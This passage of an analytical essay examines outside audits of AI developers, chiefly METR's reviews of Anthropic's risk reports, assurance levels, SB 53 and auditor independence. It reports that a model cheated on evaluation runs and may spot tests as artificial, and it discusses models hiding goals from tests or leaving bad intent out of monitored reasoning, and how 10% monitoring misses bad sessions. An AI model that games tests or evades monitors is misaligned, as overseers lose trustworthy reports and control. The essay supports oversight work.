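| Models trained in this way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
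| Alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

One of METR's two major objections was that the model might recognise the test scenarios as artificial. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR had also seen it cheat in 19 runs, compared with five for Claude Opus 4.5, though the two counts are not strictly comparable.

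The other objection concerned the model's capability, one of the two quantities in any safety factor. Anthropic offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do alone. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three first said that the model could likely be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said that this was already possible. Anthropic reported that all five changed their answers after it contacted them, and that none of the 16 then believed the model could be made into such a replacement within three months.

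METR also noted that Anthropic did not say, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would contradict its claim about dangerous goals. Without that, readers cannot compare the observed behaviour with a required level.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR had said that Anthropic should state more clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a form that tests could refute. Such a statement would amount to a danger threshold.

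METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the sessions in which staff use its coding agent, instead of 10%. If the monitored sessions are a random 10% sample and the monitor detects every bad session in it, a single bad session still has a 90% chance of going undetected. It would take 22 bad sessions for the chance of detecting at least one to reach 90%.

METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to anyone, and it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

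### From judging arguments to measuring

METR had some measurements of its own for the March review, but it had not collected the main ones for that purpose. It does not report repeating any of Anthropic's tests. Repeating a measurement requires more access than judging an argument, as METR found the year before with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic how it had calculated the increase in effective compute between models, the quantity on which the company's old sixfold buffer was based. Anthropic explained its method and later gave more details, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. METR was an invited reviewer with the unredacted report, so ordinary readers could not have verified them either.

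METR had a way to test what Anthropic told it. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to silently hide a relevant ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. METR conducted only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it.

The questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This matters because a model under such pressure may learn to leave its bad intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read.

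METR had much more access in autumn 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

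If METR's baseline matched the one in Anthropic's policy, the realized factor against the threshold of a doubled rate would be:

- best estimate: 2 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.05
- lower end of the interval: 2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33
- upper end of the interval: 2 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.71

When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4, which would give a factor of 1.43. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

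Applying the policy also involves estimating how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, progress without AI would be about 1.18 times the old pace, and AI would multiply that by about 1.6.

An outsider was able to estimate a realized safety factor, with an interval, for a threshold Anthropic had set, but readers can't repeat the work because of the company's redactions.

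### Reviews of the Risk Reports

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has rules for who may review its Risk Reports and what they may see. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Their organization should not depend entirely on AI companies for its revenue and reputation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic then gives them the report, except anything it must withhold for legal reasons, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

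About once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

An external review can become compulsory when a model passes the research threshold, but Anthropic had not concluded that any model in its February or August reports had done so. The trust had not requested a review of the August report either when Mowshowitz wrote about it. METR still reviewed the section on automated research in both reports.

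METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic's report relied on the same survey of 16 employees, and METR had now seen the questions. The lowest probability employees could choose for the model becoming a replacement researcher within three months was "<50% chance", so the result would be the same whether they all believed the chance was 40% or 1%.

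The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. One table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and an option such as "<1% chance".

Anthropic had also recorded a "no" for one employee who had never directly answered the question, as METR pointed out in its original review. The correct count was 15 employees who put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one who did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published both its original review and a version that reflected the expected changes.

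The survey also used the wrong threshold, full automation of research. METR argued that progress could speed up dramatically before then, for instance if AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. A company that measures its distance from full automation could therefore be closer to danger than it thinks.

METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the relevant expertise. Checking every safety margin a developer claims requires more than one expert reviewer.

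Outsiders can check some rules without special access. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* uses the company's own announcements to argue that outside partners had Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic published the analysis its policy required. This check was possible because the policy tied publication of the analysis to an event.

### Four levels of assurance

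These reviews differed widely in length and access, so readers need to know how much confidence each one justifies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for this. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification by third parties of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

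| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with some safety filters switched off, and limited internal information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inside of key systems, all safeguards removable, training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training runs |
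| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Highly sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. If significant investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

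METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks and ten business days of access through an interface, which is close to AAL-1. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The eleven weeks at Anthropic look more like AAL-2, but they covered only one risk.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the rest of the company. A company may have an unreleased model that is more capable than its public one, or versions with weaker safeguards for particular customers. It can also change the tools or filters around a model after the audit. Good safeguards on the public product also do little if someone can steal the weights.

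### Which level would verify a safety factor

If a company has stated a required safety factor in a published framework, anyone can read it there. An auditor needs the decision records available at AAL-2 to confirm that the company set the factor before seeing the test results and applied it when deciding on a release.

Most frameworks don't give an auditor such a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. The lack of a quantitative risk tolerance was among the most common gaps. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks on each criterion would score only 52%.

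The realized factor depends much more on access. In the earlier example, with a danger threshold of 40 hours and a required factor of 4, auditors at three levels might examine the same company and find:

| Level | What the auditor measures | Realized factor | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The released model, with ordinary elicitation: 5 hours | 8 | 1 |
| AAL-2 | The same model, with better elicitation: 15 hours | 2.7 | −0.33 |
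| AAL-3 | An unreleased model that staff already use: 30 hours | 1.3 | −0.67 |

The AAL-1 auditor has made no error, but because the test may miss some ability, it can only show that the factor is at most 8. An upper bound can prove that a model fails a requirement, but not that it passes. AAL-2 could be enough to verify both factors for a particular model if the company is honest and the auditor elicits the model's abilities well. Verifying a claim about every model the company has would take AAL-3. AAL-4 matters when the auditor has to assume that the company may be cheating, for example under a treaty between rival countries.

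An auditor can check how the company arrived at 40 hours as the point where danger starts and whether it ignored contrary evidence, but more access to the company would not settle whether that figure is correct.

### What happens after a finding

An audit improves safety only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looks for public evidence that companies act on these evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

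Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. The researchers then examined 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

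That leaves 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, with a documented response. The true number of responses is probably higher, because a company can fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the person who found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154, they would have responded to 102 findings, or 57%. Outsiders can't tell whether the real figure is closer to 14% or 57%, which is a problem for anyone relying on these evaluations.

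Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. In food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they note, oversight bodies have formal procedures for getting access, requiring a response and checking that the company has fixed the problem. For example, EASA would not accept the A380's wing until Airbus strengthened it. An AI evaluator who finds a negative margin can publish the result but cannot require the developer to respond.

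METR's reviews were more effective than this average suggests, since Anthropic corrected its reports several times. But METR had asked for better wording, evidence and analysis, which required little of the company. None of the three reviews of Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to May 2026 concluded that the overall risk was too high, so they don't show how Anthropic would respond to that conclusion.

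### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some published claims legal force. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

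The law doesn't set a threshold or a required distance from one, and it doesn't require an outside audit. A company may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them. For large developers, this ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

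This rule would be much easier to apply to numerical margins. Suppose a developer promises a safety factor of 4 and says its new model meets it, but its own tests show a factor of 2. The attorney general could compare the two figures. If the developer had instead called the model "sufficiently far" from the threshold, the state would first have to establish what that meant. This gives companies that want to avoid liability a reason to keep their promises vague.

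*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. If the state asked developers for a stated margin and the reasons for it, the rule against misleading statements would cover those too.

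They also say that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. That seems necessary, because the attorney general can't compare a promised margin with the actual one until someone measures it. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so how California settles these questions may affect other states too.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. Cost is therefore a stronger reason to exempt small developers than to exempt frontier companies.

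Skilled auditors may be harder to find than money. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks of work and covered one risk. At that rate, covering four types of risk at five companies twice a year would take about 1,120 person-weeks, or 24 people working full time, which is two-thirds the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit. That is achievable, but the auditors would also need expertise in biology and security that METR says it doesn't have.

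Secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in the autumn assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is commercially convenient, but it is also legitimate if AI progress is itself a source of danger. The amount of redaction varies a lot. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

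An auditor can often publish a ratio without the data behind it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the acceleration of 1.97 as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers would still have to trust METR's calculation.

That trust depends on the auditor's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but accepted free tokens. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A company unhappy with a review could decline to take part in the next one, and METR would lose the access that makes its work valuable.

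Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's reviews of the sabotage report in March and the research section in May. It did not use the veto, and METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions. For the reviews published in November, METR says Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had used that right.

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and, at the higher levels, be paid by someone other than the company they audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Some of the authors work at METR and other organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the proposal, but the protections would restrict their employers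 too.

### Audits that expire

Even a careful audit can be out of date when it is published. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. METR published its review 113 days later, on 5 November, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after the review. Suppose METR had confirmed a safety factor of 4 for Anthropic's best model in July. If time horizons double every four months, the factor for the company's best model would have fallen to about 2.1 by 5 November.

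Faster reviews would help, but an auditor with only ten days will miss more. Brundage and colleagues suggest more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors could examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major training run or release when it happens, and automatically monitor changes to a model's tools and filters.

They also want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when one of them no longer holds. For a capability margin, an auditor might write that a factor of 4 is valid only until the developer has a model with a time horizon above 10 hours, or until better elicitation raises the old model's result above that level. The developer would have to report new measurements promptly, including those for unreleased models, much as US reactor operators must report large shifts in their calculated peak temperature.
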